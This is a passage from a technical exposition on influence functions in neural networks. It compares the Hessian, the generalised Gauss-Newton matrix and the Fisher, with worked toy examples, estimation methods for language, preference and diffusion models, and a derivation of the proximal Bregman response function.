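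At a minimum of the training loss, the average of Jᵢᵀuᵢ is zero, but individual output gradients can still be large because errors on different examples can balance. For example, a model with one parameter θ might output θ on one input and θ² on another, with labels 2 and 0.5 and squared error. The derivative of its training loss is θ³ − 1, so the loss is strictly convex and its only minimum is at θ = 1, where G is 2.5, R is 0.5 and H is 3. Every assumption behind the influence formula holds, so the Hessian gives the correct derivative, and using G instead makes every influence estimate 20% too large.

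Large errors can also cancel within R. If we add a second example to the toy network with the same input and the label −0.5, then a = b = 0.5 becomes a minimum. The output gradients are −0.75 and +0.75, and R is zero, although the bound is still 0.75. The errors cancel completely only because the two inputs are identical, since the output's second derivatives generally differ between inputs.

Under cross-entropy, G and R both shrink as the fit improves. If the model gives the correct label probability 1 − q, the absolute output gradients sum to 2q, and for small q the eigenvalues of the output Hessian also sum to about 2q. G and R therefore approach zero at about the same rate, and their relative size depends on how the network's second derivatives compare with its squared first derivatives.

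For example, we can turn the toy network into a binary classifier with logit ab and label 1. At a = b = 2, the model assigns the correct label a probability of p = 0.982. The nonzero eigenvalue of G is 0.141, and the eigenvalues of R are ±0.018, about an eighth as large. If a = b = t, this ratio is 1/(2pt²), so further training reduces it mainly by making the weights larger. Squared error behaves differently because its output Hessian stays at 1 regardless of fit.

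With a fixed damping λ, H and G still eventually give the same influence estimates, because both become much smaller than λ. But by then the estimates are close to a plain dot product of gradients, so their agreement is little evidence that G reproduces the Hessian's curvature well.

*On the linearity of large non-linear models* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020) proves that some networks become nearly linear in their parameters as they get wider. In a network with hidden layers of width m and a linear output layer, the gradient of the output stays about the same size as m grows, while the spectral norm of the output's second-derivative matrix shrinks like 1/√m, up to logarithmic factors. R therefore becomes small even if the errors do not.

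Liu and colleagues show that the result fails if the network's output passes through a nonlinear activation, and generally also if the network contains a narrow bottleneck layer. A classifier's softmax doesn't count as a nonlinear output if the logits are treated as the network's output, because the softmax is then part of the loss. The theorem also assumes a particular scaling of the weights and covers only parameters within a fixed distance of their random initialization. It may not describe a practical network that has moved far from its initialization and learned new features.

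A small R can still matter, as a wider version of the toy network shows. Its output is (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼbⱼx, with m = 10,000 hidden units, weights drawn from a standard normal distribution, and an error of −0.75 on the single example. G has one nonzero eigenvalue, about 2. R has 20,000 eigenvalues, half of them 0.0075 and half −0.0075. In every direction orthogonal to the eigenvector for G's nonzero eigenvalue, the Hessian's curvature therefore comes entirely from R.

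The influence formula inverts the matrix, so what matters in each direction is the size of R relative to the damped curvature there. A short identity makes this precise:

(G + λI)⁻¹ − (H + λI)⁻¹ = (G + λI)⁻¹ R (H + λI)⁻¹

In the wide toy network with λ = 0.01, G gives a multiplier of 100 in every direction where it has zero curvature. The Hessian gives about 57 in some of these directions and 400 in others. With λ = 0.1, G gives 10 and the Hessian gives between 9.3 and 10.8. Comparing R with the largest eigenvalue of G would suggest that replacing the Hessian with G is harmless for both values of λ.

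*Mixed precision Newton's method for optimization* (2026) explains that the convergence of the Gauss-Newton method depends on the size of the dropped term relative to JᵀJ. Dropping the term is less of a problem in optimisation than in influence estimation, because an optimiser can correct a poor step at the next one, while an influence estimate uses the inverse only once.

**Piecewise-linear activations.** The ReLU activation returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the origin, where it is undefined. With the other layers held fixed, the output of a ReLU network is piecewise linear in the weights of any one layer, so the blocks of R that belong to a single layer are zero. Blocks that pair two different layers are generally nonzero, because the output contains products of their weights. Hong and colleagues illustrate this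 with the network w₂·ReLU(w₁x), which matches the toy network when w₁x is positive.

The Hessian of a ReLU network coincides with G only within layers, although Martens concludes that the two coincide wherever the Hessian is defined. He adds up the curvature of the individual activation functions but leaves out the curvature that arises when a layer multiplies its weights by activities that depend on earlier weights. The toy network has no curved activation functions, yet its R still has −0.75 off the diagonal.

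Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann (2021) derive the exact Hessian blocks for deep linear networks with squared error in *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps*. The within-layer blocks do not involve the labels. R lies entirely in the blocks between layers, and it depends on the data only through the average product of prediction error and input. If this average is zero, R is zero even if the errors are large.

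A nonzero R with zero diagonal blocks must have both positive and negative eigenvalues, because R is symmetric and its eigenvalues add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, which is zero. With two layers, the nonzero eigenvalues come in pairs of equal size and opposite sign. *The Hessian perspective into the Nature of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) reports that about half of R's nonzero eigenvalues are negative.

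In a ReLU network, G and H have identical within-layer blocks. Methods that ignore all curvature between layers, such as K-FAC, which further approximates G, therefore lose nothing more by starting from G instead of H. This does not hold for networks with smooth activations such as GELU, or for attention layers, which multiply several of their own weight matrices together.

### Multiplying by G and inverting it

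G is as large as H, so for a big network we can only work with products Gv. Schraudolph showed how to compute such products in time proportional to the number of parameters. For each example the computation has three steps:

1. **Jacobian-vector product.** A forward pass that carries derivatives along with the activations gives Jv, the rate at which the K outputs change along v.
2. **Output-Hessian product.** Multiplying by A gives another vector of length K. For softmax cross-entropy and w = Jv, the k-th entry is pₖ(wₖ − Σⱼ pⱼwⱼ), so we never have to write down the K-by-K matrix.
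3. **Vector-Jacobian product.** Ordinary backpropagation multiplies the result by Jᵀ.

Averaging over examples gives Gv. In the toy network with v = (1, 0), the steps give 0.5, then 0.5, then (0.25, 0.25), which is the first column of G. No step uses a second derivative of the network, and Martens describes the total amount of computation as similar to that of standard backpropagation.

These products can go straight into conjugate gradients or LiSSA, and any positive damping makes G + λI positive definite, as both solvers require.

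G is also easier than H to estimate from part of the data. Martens points out that every example adds a positive semidefinite matrix to G, so contributions from different examples cannot cancel. An estimate of G from a single batch never has the spurious negative eigenvalues that a batch Hessian can have. R is harder to estimate from a batch because it may be a small average of large positive and negative contributions.

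The three-factor form also limits the rank of G, which is the number of independent directions with nonzero curvature. Each example contributes a matrix of rank at most K, so the rank of G is at most NK. With softmax cross-entropy it is at most N(K − 1), because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the loss. For a network with a million parameters and 1,000 training examples in 10 classes, at most 9,000 of the million eigenvalues are nonzero. For a language model, the limit is usually too high to constrain the rank, since every predicted token counts as an example and the vocabulary is large.

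Singh and colleagues give an exact formula for the rank of G in deep linear networks with squared error. The rank is q(r + K − q), where r is the number of dimensions the inputs span and q is the smallest of r, K and the hidden widths, provided that every weight matrix has the largest rank its shape allows. With inputs that span 784 dimensions, 10 outputs and wide hidden layers, the rank is 7,840 however many parameters the hidden layers add. A single linear layer with the same inputs and outputs also has 7,840 weights, and a deep linear network can represent only what such a layer can.

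When NK is smaller than the number of parameters p, we can invert a smaller matrix instead. Dangel and colleagues factor each output Hessian as A = BBᵀ. For softmax cross-entropy, B = diag(√p) − p√pᵀ, where p is the vector of probabilities and the square roots apply to each entry. If V is the matrix with all the blocks JᵢᵀBᵢ/√N side by side, then G = VVᵀ, and a standard identity gives

(G + λI)⁻¹g = (1/λ) [ g − V (VᵀV + λI)⁻¹ Vᵀg ]

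The right side requires inverting only an NK-by-NK matrix. VᵀV is called a Gram matrix because its entries are dot products between the columns of V. In the toy network, V is the column (0.5, 0.5), so VᵀV is 0.5. With λ = 0.1, the identity gives −0.625 (1, 1), and the dot product with g = −0.375 (1, 1) is again 0.469.

In the example with a million parameters, the Gram matrix has 100 million entries, while G has a trillion. V would have 10 billion entries, so it may be better to compute products with V as needed than to store it.

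The Gram matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues as G. With squared error, it equals the network's tangent kernel up to scaling. This kernel measures how similarly two examples' outputs respond to changes in the parameters. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi, 2024) shows that G governs short-term training as long as this kernel stays fixed, while R describes how the kernel changes.

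### The case that R carries real curvature

Dauphin and colleagues object to the common habit of dropping R, because R contains all of the Hessian's information about the network's second derivatives. They trained image classifiers with a penalty on the size of the gradient, which introduces a Hessian-vector product into every update. Without the penalty, networks with ReLU and GELU activations both reached 76.8% accuracy on ImageNet. As the penalty grew to a moderate strength, the GELU networks improved and the ReLU networks got worse.

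To find the cause, they changed only the second derivative that the software used for each activation. ReLU networks with an artificial bump as the second derivative nearly matched GELU, while GELU networks with the second derivative set to zero did about as badly as ReLU. The activation's second derivative affects R but not G, so these results are strong evidence that R caused the difference in performance.

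In another experiment they penalised the sum of the eigenvalues of either H or G. The penalty on G raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, while the penalty on H, which includes R, brought little improvement. R therefore matters here too, but in this case including it makes the penalty less effective.

These results concern whole training runs. Dauphin and colleagues accept that R can become small late in training, and influence functions use the curvature at the end of training, so the experiments do not show that dropping R damages attributions.

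The negative Hessian eigenvalues of trained networks are more direct evidence, because each one sets a minimum size for R. At a batch size of 64, Meterez and colleagues found negative eigenvalues in the preconditioned Hessian that were as large in magnitude as the positive ones. Preconditioning leaves G positive semidefinite, so the preconditioned R must be at least that large. However, if this curvature comes from nearly inactive neurons, as they suspect, it would hardly affect gradients that barely involve those neurons.

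Dauphin and colleagues explain that a ReLU network's curvature is concentrated at the points where neurons switch on or off. Standard software sets the second derivative to zero there, so even an "exact" Hessian omits this part of R. If removing an example moves the parameters across such a boundary, neither H nor G accounts for the effect.

Martens argues that G may still be a better guide than the Hessian over long distances. A convex loss that is bounded below cannot curve downwards forever, so negative curvature must give way to non-negative curvature further along any direction. The network's contribution to the curvature also probably changes sign often, because it depends on the signs of many activation curvatures and loss gradients. Several researchers have found that G works much better than the Hessian for training neural networks.

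This argument applies less well to influence functions. An optimiser takes long steps, while an influence estimate is a derivative that we extrapolate to a weight change of only 1/N. At a strict minimum the Hessian gives that derivative exactly, so the estimate from G has some error whenever R is nonzero and affects the gradients involved. Hong and colleagues also caution that preferring G in optimisation does not make R irrelevant to influence functions. The argument for G is stronger when training stops short of a minimum, because the estimate from the Hessian is then no longer the derivative of a retrained optimum and can even have an impossible sign.

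## When is the Fisher the same matrix, and how is it estimated?

Papers on influence functions often treat "Gauss-Newton" and "Fisher" as two names for one matrix. With softmax cross-entropy or squared error, F and G are indeed equal for any dataset and any parameters, even if the model has not converged or fits the data badly. We can then estimate G by drawing labels at random and running backpropagation, because the definition of the Fisher involves only ordinary gradients. With other losses the two matrices can differ, and sometimes only the Fisher is usable.

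### Training inputs, model labels

The Fisher describes a probability distribution, so we first have to read the loss as a negative log-likelihood, L = −log p(y | x, θ). For cross-entropy, p(y | x, θ) is the softmax probability of the label. For squared error it is the density of a Gaussian whose mean is the network's output and whose variance is 1, up to a constant in the loss. Martens explains that many other losses also define a distribution, with density proportional to exp(−L), as long as exp(−L) has the same finite integral over y for every output. The Fisher is then

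F = (1/N) Σᵢ E[ ∇log p(ỹ | xᵢ, θ) ∇log p(ỹ | xᵢ, θ)ᵀ ]

The inputs xᵢ come from the training set, but each label ỹ comes from the model's prediction for that input, not from the observed labels. Statisticians usually also average over the true distribution of inputs, which we rarely know. Kunstner and colleagues warn that some authors therefore call the matrix above the "empirical Fisher", although machine learning researchers use that name for the matrix with observed labels.

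A second form of F follows from the fact that the probabilities of all labels add up to 1 for any θ. Differentiating that sum once, and then again, gives for a single input

Σ_y p(y) ∇log p(y) = 0

Σ_y p(y) ∇log p(y) ∇log p(y)ᵀ + Σ_y p(y) ∇²log p(y) = 0

By the first equation, the gradient averages to zero over the model's own labels. By the second, the expected outer product equals the expected negative second derivative:

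F = (1/N) Σᵢ E[ −∇²log p(ỹ | xᵢ, θ) ]

For example, suppose a binary classifier gives label 1 a probability of 0.9. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit is −0.1 for label 1 and 0.9 for label 0. Its average is 0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, and its average square is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. The second derivative of the loss is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for either label.

The outer-product form shows that F is positive semidefinite. The second-derivative form shows that F and the Hessian H both average the second derivatives of the loss over the training inputs, but H uses the observed labels while F uses labels drawn from the model's predicted distribution. In the Hessian, the network's second derivatives are multiplied by the gradients of the loss with respect to the network's outputs. These gradients average to zero over the model's labels, so F contains no second derivatives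 of the network.

### The Fisher and the natural gradient

F also measures how much a change in the parameters alters the model's predictions. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. If we move the parameters by a small δ, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is about ½ δᵀFδ. Amari's natural gradient descent multiplies each gradient by F⁻¹. For very small steps, this gives the steepest descent when we measure distance by the change in the predictions instead of the change in the parameters.

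When F replaces the Hessian, the influence formula estimates that removing example m moves the parameters by (1/N) F⁻¹ g_m. This is a natural-gradient step of size 1/N that raises the loss on the removed example.

If F is invertible, the estimate g_qᵀF⁻¹g_m does not depend on how we parameterise the network. For instance, measuring one weight in different units changes the gradients and F in ways that cancel. The Hessian has this property only where the gradient of the training loss is zero. Damping removes the property for both matrices, because the penalty λI puts on moving a parameter depends on that parameter's units.

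Martens argues that the steepest-descent picture cannot justify steps of ordinary size, because a straight line in parameter space is generally not straight in the space of predictions. He prefers to see natural gradient descent as an approximate second-order method, with F approximating the Hessian, mainly because F so often equals G.

### Why F equals G

The proof has three steps:

1. **Chain rule.** The gradient for a sampled label is Jᵢᵀũᵢ, where ũᵢ is the output gradient for that label. The Jacobian does not depend on the label, so it comes out of the expectation: F = (1/N) Σᵢ Jᵢᵀ E[ũᵢũᵢᵀ] Jᵢ.
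2. **The second form, applied to the outputs.** The identity between outer products and second derivatives also holds for derivatives with respect to the outputs. The middle factor E[ũᵢũᵢᵀ] is therefore the output Hessian, averaged over the model's labels.
3. **Independence from the label.** G has the same structure, but its middle factor is the output Hessian for the observed label. If the output Hessian is the same for every label, averaging over labels changes nothing, and F = G.

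The third step decides whether the equality holds. It works whenever the distribution belongs to an exponential family and the network's outputs are its natural parameters. This means that the log-likelihood has the form

log p(y | f) = fᵀT(y) − Φ(f) + log h(y)

where T(y) is some function of the label, log h(y) does not involve the outputs, and Φ(f) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The label and the outputs meet only in fᵀT(y), which is linear in f and disappears when we differentiate twice. The output Hessian is therefore ∇²Φ(f) for every label.

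For the softmax, T(y) is the vector 1_y with a 1 for the label's class, and Φ is log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The output gradient for a sampled label is p − 1_ỹ, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities. The average of 1_ỹ is p, and the average of 1_ỹ1_ỹᵀ is diag(p), so

E[(p − 1_ỹ)(p − 1_ỹ)ᵀ] = diag(p) − ppᵀ

which is the output Hessian of softmax cross-entropy. With p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the first diagonal entry of the outer product is 0.09 if the sampled label is class 1 and 0.49 otherwise. The average is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, which equals 0.7 − 0.7².

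Dangel and colleagues point out that we can drop the expectation over labels from the second-derivative form but not from the outer-product form. A single outer product depends on its label, and only the average over labels drawn from the model's predictive distribution equals G.

Kunstner and colleagues credit Heskes with the result for squared error, Pascanu and Bengio for cross-entropy, and Martens for exponential families in general. Statisticians knew it earlier from Fisher scoring, a fitting method.

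### Estimating the Fisher

Conjugate gradients and LiSSA need only products of F with a vector v, and the three-step product for G gives Fv exactly, without sampling labels. Lev and Wilson (2024), in *The Approximate Fisher Influence Function*, replace the Hessian with F in the influence formula and compare the computation needed for the products that LiSSA uses. A Hessian-vector product takes about as much computation as four evaluations of the model, and a Fisher-vector product about as much as three.

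Other methods need the outer products themselves. With K classes, there are several ways to get them:

| Labels for each training input | Backward passes per input | Estimate of F |
|---|---|---|
| Every class, weighted by its probability | K | Exact |
| One sampled label | 1 | Unbiased but noisy |
| M sampled labels | M | Unbiased, with error shrinking as 1/√M |
| The most likely label | 1 | Biased |

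Using one sampled label per input takes the same amount of computation as using the observed label, so the empirical Fisher is not meaningfully faster. However, one label per input limits the rank of the estimate to N, the number of training examples. With 1,000 training examples and 10 classes, the estimate has rank at most 1,000, compared with at most 9,000 for G.

The estimate improves with more sampled labels per input (M), and Dangel and colleagues show it approaching the exact matrix on a small network with 100 synthetic examples. But Kunstner and colleagues consider extra sampling an inefficient way to get an accurate estimate, because the M backward passes for one input share the same Jacobian and repeat most of the work. With 10 classes, 10 samples also take as many backward passes as the exact sum. Sampling makes more sense when the number of classes (K) is large. With a vocabulary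 of 50,000 tokens, the exact sum takes 50,000 backward passes for every predicted token.

Some software skips the random draw and uses the most likely label instead. In the binary example with p = 0.9, the estimate is then 0.01 instead of 0.09. With squared error, the most likely label is the network's own output, so every gradient is zero and so is the estimate of F.

An unbiased estimate of F does not give an unbiased influence estimate, because the influence formula inverts the matrix. In the toy network abx, with one training example and a = b = 0.5, a sampled label is 0.25 + ε, where ε is standard normal noise, and the estimate of F is ε²G. With λ = 0.1, the exact influence of the example on its own loss is 0.469. The estimated influence is 1.25 when ε = 0.5 and 0.134 when ε = 2. Its average over many draws is about 1.14, more than twice the exact value.

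The bias is large here because there is only one training example. In a large dataset, the noise mostly averages out in directions that affect many predictions, but it can remain substantial in directions that affect only a few.

### Why outer products suit layer-wise methods

Even one layer's block of F can be too large to store, so K-FAC approximates each block by a product of two small matrices. Take a fully connected layer that computes s = Wa from its input a. Backpropagation gives the gradient of the loss with respect to W as daᵀ, where d is the gradient with respect to s. If we stack the columns of this matrix into one long vector, its outer product with itself is

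aaᵀ ⊗ ddᵀ

Here ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which replaces each entry of the first matrix with that entry times the second matrix. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the block has a trillion entries, while aaᵀ and ddᵀ have a million each.

This factorisation is exact for a single gradient, but an average of Kronecker products is generally not a Kronecker product. K-FAC approximates that average with the Kronecker product of the averages of aaᵀ and ddᵀ. The average of aaᵀ comes from forward passes and does not depend on the labels, so sampling the labels affects only the average of ddᵀ.

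We could also start from the definition of G, factor each output Hessian as BBᵀ, and backpropagate every column of B, but this takes K backward passes per input. Dangel and colleagues describe the sampled gradients as a randomised version of these K vectors. In this setting, the main benefit of F = G is that one ordinary backward pass per input is enough to estimate the factors of G.

### Sampling labels for a language model

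A language model's loss on a text of T tokens is a sum of T cross-entropies, one for each next-token prediction. To estimate the Fisher:

1. Run the model on the real training text.
2. At each position, draw a token from the model's predicted distribution and use it as the label there.
3. Backpropagate the summed loss for these labels, and take the outer product of the resulting gradient with itself.

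We keep the training text as the model's input when we sample the labels. If the text is "The cat sat" and the model samples "dog" after "The", the input for the next prediction is still "The cat". The labels then don't match the text, but this is correct because G uses Jacobians computed on the training inputs. Feeding the samples back into the model would give the Fisher of the model as a distribution over whole texts, with Jacobians computed on text the model generated.

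The gradient for the text is a sum over positions, g̃ = Σₜ g̃ₜ, so its outer product contains T² terms. With 512 tokens, 512 of these pair a position with itself and 261,632 pair two different positions. G contains only the first kind, because the loss is a sum with one term per position. The cross-position terms vanish in expectation because we draw the labels independently once the text is fixed. For two different positions s and t,

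E[g̃ₛ g̃ₜᵀ] = E[g̃ₛ] E[g̃ₜ]ᵀ = 0

since each gradient averages to zero over the model's labels. Suppose two positions each have two possible tokens with probability 0.5, and the same parameter shifts both logits equally. Each derivative is +0.5 or −0.5, so the square of their sum is 1 or 0 with equal probability. The average is 0.5, which is the sum of the two separate curvatures of 0.25. In any single draw, however, the cross-position terms are not zero, and they add noise to the estimate.

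The loss has to be a sum over tokens, not a mean. For a text of T tokens, taking the mean divides G by T but the outer product by T², so the estimate becomes T times too small. If the texts differ in length, taking the mean also gives long texts too little weight.

### Losses that need more care

F depends only on the model's predicted distribution. G also depends on where we draw the boundary between the network and the loss function, so the two can differ even for cross-entropy if we treat the probabilities as the network's output.

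Some classifiers train with the squared error ½(p − y)² instead of cross-entropy, where p is the predicted probability and y is 0 or 1. When p = 0.9, the Gauss-Newton matrix G for the logit is (0.9 × 0.1)² = 0.0081. The Fisher of the predicted class probabilities is 0.09, which is the curvature of cross-entropy rather than the loss we trained with. If we draw y from the predicted class probabilities and backpropagate the squared error, the average squared gradient is about 0.0007, which matches neither. To get G, we have to sample y from the distribution that corresponds to the loss, here a Gaussian with mean p and variance 1.

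**Learned variance.** Martens considers a network that outputs the mean μ and log-variance γ of a Gaussian. At μ = γ = 0 and y = 2, the output Hessian has rows (1, 2) and (2, 2). It has a negative eigenvalue, so the loss is not convex in the outputs and the usual G is not available. Averaging the output Hessian over labels drawn from the model's predicted distribution gives a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and ½, so F is still positive semidefinite. If we convert μ and γ into the Gaussian's natural parameters before applying the loss, G exists and equals F.

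**Preference losses.** A reward model, which scores a language model's responses, typically learns from pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. Its loss is −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the sigmoid function and r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. This is logistic regression on the score difference, so F = G if that difference is treated as the model's output. When F is estimated by sampling labels, the sampled label is which response is preferred.

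Direct preference optimisation trains a language model with the same kind of loss, but computes the score difference from the log-probabilities of the two responses. To estimate the Fisher, we should again sample which of the two responses wins. Sampling next tokens would give the Fisher of ordinary language modelling, which is generally a different matrix.

**Contrastive losses.** A model that matches images to captions often uses a softmax over the similarity scores between an image and all the captions in a batch. If we treat those scores as the outputs, F = G, and we estimate F by sampling a caption as the label. If we treat the image and caption embeddings as the outputs instead, F and G are no longer equal. Each score is a product of two embeddings, so its second derivatives are not all zero, and the output Hessian depends on which caption is correct. Removing one pair also changes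 the loss on every other pair in its batch, which is a separate problem for the influence formula.

**Weight decay.** A penalty (δ/2)‖θ‖² in the training loss adds δI to the Hessian. F does not include this curvature, because the penalty is not part of the predicted distribution. Lev and Wilson, for example, define F from the loss without the penalty, which is a separate term in their training objective. We then invert F + δI, plus any damping. The δI term looks like damping, but it comes from the training loss, so including it doesn't change what we are estimating.

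### Diffusion models

Diffusion models generate images by gradually removing noise. In training, we add random noise to an image at a randomly chosen level, and the network predicts the noise that we added. The loss on an image is the squared prediction error, averaged over noise levels and noise draws. Mlodozeniec, Eschenhagen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, compare two ways of defining G for this loss:

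- **Boundary at the network's output.** The output Hessian is 2I, so G is the average of 2JᵀJ over images, noise levels and noise draws. It equals the Hessian if the network is linear in its parameters.
- **Boundary at exp(−loss).** The outer function is then −log, and the result is the average outer product of the gradients of each image's loss, which is the empirical Fisher. It equals the Hessian only if exp(−loss) is linear in the parameters, which is much less plausible.

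They chose the first. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 output values, so computing the exact matrix would take 3,072 backward passes per noisy image. They add fresh Gaussian noise to the network's prediction, treat the sum as the target, and backpropagate. This is the same as sampling a label, and any noise with the right covariance would work, including random signs. Their main formula gives twice G because it combines noise of variance 1 with a squared error that has no factor of ½, but the derivation in their appendix has the correct scale.

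The resulting matrix is a Fisher for the noise predictions, not for the distribution over finished images, whose log-likelihood is hard to compute.

The actual noise does not appear in this G, because the output Hessian does not depend on the target. D-TRAK, an earlier attribution method for diffusion models, replaces the target noise with zero because doing so improved the LDS. This changes D-TRAK's curvature matrix, which is an empirical Fisher, but would leave G unchanged.

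To test their choice, Mlodozeniec and colleagues computed the LDS on CIFAR-2, a small image dataset with two classes. They approximated each matrix with K-FAC and EK-FAC:

| Approximation | Boundary at the network's output | Boundary at exp(−loss) |
|---|---|---|
| K-FAC | 0.206 | 0.176 |
| EK-FAC | 0.267 | 0.252 |

The first choice did better in both rows, but with EK-FAC the gap is only 0.015, and each score has a standard error of 0.009. Re-estimating the eigenvalues made a larger difference than moving the boundary. The comparison is also weak evidence about the exact empirical Fisher, because this version of K-FAC handles the noise draws separately for both matrices, so they differ only in whether the targets come from the model's predictions or from the actual noise.

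The gap to *TRAK*, which uses the empirical Fisher with randomly projected gradients, is much larger. On CIFAR-2, *TRAK* scored 0.103 with the best damping and 0.013 with a default value, while EK-FAC with the first boundary scored 0.267 and 0.262, respectively. The projections may account for much of this gap, so it can't be attributed to the matrix alone. Mlodozeniec and colleagues did not measure how closely any of these matrices approximates the Hessian.

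## What question does an influence estimate with the GGN matrix answer?

When training stops short of a minimum, an influence estimate with the GGN matrix is the exact derivative of the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), not of a retrained optimum. Bae and colleagues introduced the PBRF while trying to explain why influence estimates for neural networks agree so poorly with retraining.

### The mismatch with retraining

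Much of the evidence for this mismatch came from *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, by Samyadeep Basu, Phillip Pope and Soheil Feizi. They computed estimates with the Hessian, removed influential training examples one at a time, and retrained each network starting from its trained parameters.

The smallest network classified iris flowers with one hidden layer of five units, so its Hessian could be inverted exactly. With weight decay, the Spearman correlation between the influence estimates and the results of retraining was 0.97. Without weight decay, the Hessian was singular, and with a damping of 0.001 the correlation was only 0.508. Widening a similar network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

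For larger image classifiers, they took the test image with the highest loss and the 40 training images with the most influence on it. The Spearman correlations varied a great deal:

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
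| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, deeper networks did worse and weight decay always helped. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, two of the four networks did better without weight decay. Each number comes from a single test image, so the smaller differences may mean little.

On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, every correlation was below 0.15. Basu and colleagues suspected that the retraining itself was unreliable and checked by training the original model for two more epochs on all the data. The loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. Changes of that size could easily hide the effect of removing one image.

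Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) concluded that influence functions in deep learning are fragile. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) still considered the reason unclear in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*.

### An objective that the trained model already minimises

Bae and colleagues had by then offered an explanation, arguing that the estimates are often accurate but answer a different question from retraining. They regard the effect of further training on an unconverged network as a nuisance, because an influence estimate is meant to isolate the effect of the example.

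Their solution is to replace the training loss with an objective that the trained model already minimises. Let θˢ be the parameters at which training stopped, whether or not they are a minimum. The PBRF is the θ that minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − ε L_m(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

**Staying close to the trained predictions.** The first term uses a Bregman divergence, which measures how far a convex function lies above its tangent. For outputs z and trained outputs zˢ, it is

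Dᵢ(z, zˢ) = L(z, yᵢ) − L(zˢ, yᵢ) − ∇L(zˢ, yᵢ)ᵀ(z − zˢ)

Because the loss is convex in the outputs, the divergence is never negative, and it is zero when z = zˢ. For squared error it equals ½‖z − zˢ‖². For softmax cross-entropy it is the KL divergence from the trained model's predicted probabilities to the new ones. The label yᵢ cancels in both cases, so the first term penalises any departure from the trained model's predictions, even where they are wrong. Up to a constant, this term is the training loss with every label replaced by the trained model's prediction.

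**Downweighting the example.** The second term is the same as in the original response function. It rewards parameters that raise the loss on example m.

**Staying close to the trained weights.** The third term is the proximity penalty that corresponds to damping.

At ε = 0 only the two penalties remain, and θˢ minimises both, so any movement away from θˢ is a response to the downweighting, however early training stopped. The PBRF describes how the parameters would move if we raised the loss on one example while trying to preserve the model's other predictions and its weights.

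Full removal corresponds to ε = 1/N. The loss on example m in the second term then cancels the same loss inside that example's divergence, leaving −(1/N) u_mᵀ(f(θ, x_m) − f(θˢ, x_m)), where u_m is the output gradient at θˢ. This term applies a constant push to the outputs for example m. In a classifier, u_m is p − 1_y, so the push lowers the logit of the correct class and raises the others. The push is weak if the model already predicts the label with near certainty.

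### Why the residual term drops out exactly

Bae and colleagues differentiate the PBRF directly only for linear models, and handle other networks by linearising the objective first. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) gives the direct derivation for nonlinear networks. They upweight examples instead of downweighting them, so their signs are reversed. With the sign convention used so far, the derivation has four steps. Here Dᵢ(θ) is the divergence on example i, and uᵢ(θ) is its output gradient at θ.

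1. **The gradient of the divergence.** The chain rule gives ∇Dᵢ(θ) = Jᵢᵀ(uᵢ(θ) − uᵢ(θˢ)), which is zero at θˢ.
2. **The second derivative.** Differentiating again gives ∇²Dᵢ(θ) = JᵢᵀAᵢJᵢ + Σₖ (uᵢₖ(θ) − uᵢₖ(θˢ)) ∇²fᵢₖ. At θˢ the second sum is zero, so the average over the training examples is exactly G.
3. **Stationarity.** If r(ε) is the minimiser, then (1/N) Σᵢ ∇Dᵢ(r(ε)) + λ(r(ε) − θˢ) − ε ∇L_m(r(ε)) = 0.
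4. **Differentiation in ε.** At ε = 0 this becomes (G + λI) r′(0) − g_m = 0, so r′(0) = (G + λI)⁻¹ g_m.

The result is the influence formula with the damped GGN matrix. The Hessian of the training loss includes a residual term R, in which the network's second derivatives are multiplied by the output gradients. In the Hessian of the divergence, they are instead multiplied by the change in the output gradients from their values at θˢ, where training stopped. This change is zero at θˢ, so G is the exact Hessian of the divergence there, even if R is large.

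The derivation also doesn't require the training gradient to be zero. It needs a loss that is convex in the outputs, a positive λ, and a network that is smooth near θˢ. For a ReLU network, the last condition means that θˢ must not lie exactly where a neuron switches on or off.

We can reach the same formula by approximating the objective before minimising it. Replace the network by its linear approximation at θˢ, the loss inside the divergence by its quadratic approximation, and the loss on example m by its linear approximation. With δ = θ − θˢ, the objective becomes

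½ δᵀGδ − ε g_mᵀδ + (λ/2)‖δ‖²

The objective's gradient is zero when (G + λI)δ = ε g_m, so its minimum is at δ = ε (G + λI)⁻¹ g_m. The appendix by Bae and colleagues omits the factor ½ from the quadratic approximation of the loss. Minimizing their objective as written would put 2G in the inverse, but their final formula correctly has G.

*Steering by Influence* (2026), a paper on adjusting a language model's internal activations, concludes from this result that the damped GGN estimate is "not an approximation" but the exact influence for the PBRF. This is correct for the derivative at ε = 0. But removing an example changes ε by 1/N, and the PBRF can deviate from its linear approximation over that step.

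### The toy network

The two-parameter network with output abx, stopped at a = b = 0.5, shows how large this curvature can be. For its single training example, the PBRF minimises

½(ab − 0.25)² − (ε/2)(ab − 1)² + (λ/2)[(a − 0.5)² + (b − 0.5)²]

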